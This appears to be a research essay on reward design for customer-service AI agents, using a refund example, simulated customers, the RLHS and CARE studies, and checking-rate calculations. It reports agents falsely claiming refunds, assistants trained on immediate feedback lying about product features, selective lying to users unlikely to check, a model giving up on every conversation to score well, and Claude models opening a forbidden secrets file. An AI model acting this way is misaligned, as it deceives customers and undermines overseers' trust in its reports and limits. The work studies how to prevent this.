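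With a message from the backend, the customer doesn't have to look anything up. Whenever the refund tool records a refund, the shop's system could send "We have refunded $120 to your card" through a channel the agent can't write to. But a failed refund produces no message, and a simulated user may not notice that it's missing. A designer could fix this by having the system send a summary after every chat, which would read "Changes to your account: none" if the refund failed.

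Neither method shows whether the money arrived, because a card refund in τ²-bench's shop takes 5 to 7 business days. A simulated clock solves this by jumping ahead to when the money should have arrived.

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses such a clock to test customer-service agents for the delivery company Meituan. A separate program holds the state of the business, including orders and refunds. That state changes only when someone carries out a valid action or when a scheduled event, such as the end of a refund review, falls due. If the agent only says it has issued a refund, the state stays the same. When a conversation has to wait, the clock moves forward, and the simulated user sees any effects a customer would notice, as messages, cards or page results, but not the underlying state.

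In the refund example, the program would have no record of a refund, the clock would jump ahead eight business days, and the $120 would be missing from the customer's bank statement. But in CARE, a run can end when the customer closes the conversation, so a trusting customer could say thanks and leave before the clock moved. If the customer's verdict were the reward, the designer would have to keep the clock running after the conversation ends and only then ask for the verdict.

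Jiang and colleagues don't need to show the simulated customer the outcome, because the customer's opinion doesn't decide the result. A run passes only if the agent took the required steps, did nothing forbidden and left the business in the right state. Agents are forbidden to report actions they never carried out, so an agent that falsely claims to have issued a refund can fail for the claim as well as for the missing refund.

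### Training on feedback after the outcome

No published experiment seems to have trained a refund agent on the verdicts of customers who could check. The closest evidence comes from shopping advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained assistants on feedback that came either right after a chat or after the customer had learned how the purchase turned out. (RLHS stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.)

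In their main setting, a customer chooses between three products, such as televisions, and needs one particular feature, such as 8K resolution. The assistant has a table with the price and eight features of each product. The customer can't see the features and has to ask the assistant about them. Llama-3.1-70B plays the customer, who reads the assistant's answers and then buys one product or none.

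Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons by having the same model compare chats from two stores and choose the more satisfying service. In one version, the model chose immediately after the chats. In another, called partial hindsight, it first learned whether the product the customer had bought met the requirement.

Liang and colleagues then measured two things. Satisfaction was the customer's rating from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. True utility depended on what the customer bought:

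- A customer who bought nothing got 0.
- A customer whose product lacked the required feature got −1.
- Any other customer got the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

For example, if two 8K televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one gives a utility of 1 and buying the more expensive one gives 0.77.

The results below are for Llama-2-7B, a small open-weight model that Liang and colleagues trained in two ways. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the model writes new answers throughout training, and a separate reward model, trained on the comparisons, scores them. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the model learns from a fixed set of comparisons.

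| Training method | When feedback came | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Right after the chat | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Right after the chat | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell below zero. Both rose when feedback came after the outcome. A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought a product without the feature they needed, yet their satisfaction was close to the maximum. In one example, the assistant trained on immediate feedback said that two of the three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did. The assistant trained on later feedback told the customer that none had it.

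Liang and colleagues then tested two assistants, both Llama-3-8B models trained with DPO, on 200 people. Each participant asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product. The study counted a return as regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
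|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People rated the assistants almost identically at first, and the ratings diverged once people knew what they had bought. A developer who collected only the first ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant.

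The assistants in this experiment made false claims about products, not about their own actions, and the difference affects how a designer should simulate the outcome. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulated outcome must not depend on what the assistant told the customer. One way to ensure this is to leave the conversation out of the simulating model's prompt. This works for a television because the model needs only the customer's choice and the product's real features.

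This method doesn't work for a refund, because a model given no record of the agent's work can't determine whether the agent issued one. If the designer restores the conversation, it will include "Your refund is processed," and the model will probably simulate $120 arriving. The customer would then confirm the false claim based on an outcome derived from that claim. To avoid this, the designer would need to give the model the tool results without the agent's messages, much as the state tracker in PayPal's system changes a balance only when a tool reports success.

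The simulation doesn't have to be perfect, though, because random errors in the outcome add noise but don't give the assistant an incentive to lie. When Liang and colleagues used the small assistant model itself to simulate outcomes during PPO training, utility was still positive, at 0.12 instead of 0.18.

### How often the customer has to look

Real customers don't check everything, and a designer may want simulated ones to behave similarly. Suppose a refund has failed and the simulated user checks completion claims with probability q. If it checks, it catches the lie and gives a reward of −D, where D is a penalty. If it doesn't, it accepts the claim with probability a, as before. A false claim then earns, on average,

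(1 − q)a − qD

An honest failure report earns h, so honesty pays when

q > (a − h) / (a + D)

With a = 0.95, as in the earlier examples, the customer has to check at least this often:

| Reward for an honest failure report, h | Penalty for a caught lie, D | Checking rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 89% |
| 0.10 | 1 | 44% |
| 0.50 | 0 | 47% |
| 0.50 | 1 | 23% |

If a caught lie earns nothing and an honest report earns little, the customer has to look almost every time. A penalty as large as the full reward halves that rate, and raising h to 0.50 instead roughly halves it. These figures assume that a customer who looks always spots the lie. If it misses half of the lies it checks, it has to look about twice as often when D is 0, which is impossible in the first row.

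The agent also mustn't be able to tell which customers will check, or it could learn to lie only to those who won't. Williams and colleagues trained agents that similarly learned to treat users differently. It would be safer to wait until the agent has made its claim and then decide at random whether the customer checks.

GRPO complicates the calculation when verdicts are ratings. Suppose a group of eight attempts at a failed refund contains one lie and seven honest reports that each earn 0.10. If the customer accepts the lie and rates it 0.95, its advantage is about +2.65. If the customer catches it, its advantage is about −2.65 whether the penalty is 0, 1 or 100, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the size of the gap.

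So while lies are this rare, training discourages them only if customers check more than half the time. A penalty of 1 wouldn't make a checking rate of 44% sufficient, as the table suggests, but a rate of 60% would be enough with no penalty. A designer who wants the size of the penalty to matter could skip dividing by the standard deviation.

### Credit for admitting failure

When the customer sees only messages, no value of h rewards the agent for honesty both when the refund works and when it fails. If the customer instead checks half of all claims and D is 0, a false claim earns about 0.48 on average and a true one still earns 0.95, so any h between those figures rewards honesty in both cases.

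Some designers already treat an accurate failure report as good work. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) tests voice agents on a utility company's billing line, and the agents' instructions require them to report a declined payment accurately. Ghosh (2026), in *Signed RL Environments*, describes a coding task with 17 tests, one of which fails for every correct solution. The agent earns the reward only if it reports that the test run failed.

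STT-Arena's judge also gives agents credit for reporting that a task is impossible. Hui and colleagues found that training raised a small agent's score on impossible tasks from 10% to 61%. The training relied partly on worked examples, so it isn't clear how much the credit contributed.

The danger is that the agent will give up early. An agent that reports failure without trying earns h. An agent that tries and reports honestly earns a if it succeeds and h if it fails, so trying earns p(a − h) more on average, where p is the chance of success. On a difficult request with p = 0.1, that difference is 0.085 when h is 0.10 and 0.045 when h is 0.50. If the agent also receives a penalty of 0.05 for using the tools, giving up is the better choice when h is 0.50.

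In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) finds the same trade-off in a mathematical model of training. Rewarding an agent for reporting that a task can't be solved can lead it to file a report instead of cheating, but also instead of doing honest work, so the developer has to check some of the reports and give no reward for false ones. According to Hochberg, OpenAI is expanding its graders to reward models for correctly identifying a broken task.

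An order look-up shows "refunded $0" whether the tool returned an error, policy forbade the refund or the agent never tried. The customer can therefore confirm that the agent's report of failure is true, but not that the failure was unavoidable. To check that, someone has to read the tool record or know in advance whether the refund was possible. A designer could, for example, give the higher h only when the record shows a genuine attempt or the rules forbid the refund.

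One of the CARE experiments shows that a model can give up on every conversation and still score well on the wrong measure. Jiang and colleagues used DPO to train a model to prefer corrected decisions over its earlier mistakes, and it learned to hand every conversation to a human in its first turn. Inspectors found mistakes in only 1.88% of its simulated conversations, a lower rate than the deployed model's. But it passed 15.1% of the test cases, compared with about 95% before this training. The training didn't reward admitting failure, but a generous reward for doing so could encourage the same behavior.

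### What a customer with access can still miss

A look-up lets the simulated user check only what it displays. If the order page lists refunds for items but not for shipping, the agent can refund a lamp, fail to refund its shipping, and write "all done", and the page will seem to confirm it. In one VISTA conversation, a shopping agent told a customer, "I've subscribed you to restock notifications", although it had no way to do so. An order look-up wouldn't have exposed this. A simulated clock might have, but only if the designer had thought to restock the product and have the customer wait for a message.

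Training could push an agent towards these blind spots. Liang and colleagues describe a customer who needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. An assistant trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. The customer could then confirm that the racks were adjustable but could not learn about the cheaper model. Liang and colleagues attribute this failure to feedback that covered only the product the customer had bought.

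For some simulated users, adding a tool to look up the outcome would change nothing unless the designer also changed the rules for judging success. *ARGUS* (2026) gives its simulated user a checklist of tasks and strict rules for crossing them off. The user must ignore promises and statements that something is in progress, and wait for "definitive past-tense confirmation of execution" from the agent. This sensibly guards against an agent that says "I'll refund you now", but the user would still accept "Your refund is processed" even if it were false.

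Real customers can also miss what is in front of them. Jiang and colleagues describe a customer who had paid for desserts from one restaurant, while the agent kept looking up an old order from another. The customer pointed out the mistake, but then clicked to confirm the next card on the screen, which still showed the old order. A simulated user that copied people faithfully would sometimes do the same, so a designer who wants a reliable check may have to make the simulated user more attentive than a real customer.

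A simulated user can also see too much. In another VISTA test, a simulated customer that could act only through the website had to click through its account pages to find an order number. It also picked up other account details and volunteered them to the agent, which then completed the return. The extra details hid a fault in the agent. When a customer gave only the order number, the agent said it couldn't find the order and didn't ask for anything else. An agent trained with customers that overshare may never learn to ask real customers for missing details.

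Browsing also uses a lot of tokens (chunks of text, often short words). GPT-5.4, playing the shopping customer, used about 80,000 per turn when it had to read web pages and about 500 when it had only structured tools. For a refund, a tool that returns one line about the order would use fewer tokens than browsing and reveal less.

Later outcomes depend partly on luck. If an agent issues a refund correctly and the bank rejects it three days later, a customer who judges the agent after a week will blame it even though it was honest. Jiang and colleagues decided against training on satisfaction partly because ratings also reflect late couriers, refund policy and the food itself. A narrow question, such as "Does the shop's record show your refund?", removes some of this noise. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet measured how closely their simulated customers and business match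 the real ones.

### Taking the verdict away from the user

If the simulated customer can consult a working database, the developer could score that database directly instead. This is usually the better reward for a refund, because the correct final state is easy to specify and a state check always reads the database, while a simulated customer may not. But the customer can compare the order with its own wishes, so nobody has to write down the correct final state for every task. A judge that reads the tool record doesn't need a written final state either, and it can also tell whether the agent tried, but the judges described earlier still approved many failed runs.

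A state check alone doesn't teach honesty, because a lie and an honest report about a failed refund both earn 0. It can also miss how the agent reached the result. In one of Ghosh's tasks, Claude models replaced a leaked credential, and in 11 of 24 runs they opened another service's secrets file. The rules forbade this, but the final state didn't show it. Ghosh therefore computes the reward from both the final state and a record of actions that the agent can't alter. A refund system could use a similar record to compare the agent's claims with its tool calls, and have the customer rate only what a customer can judge, such as whether the explanation was clear.
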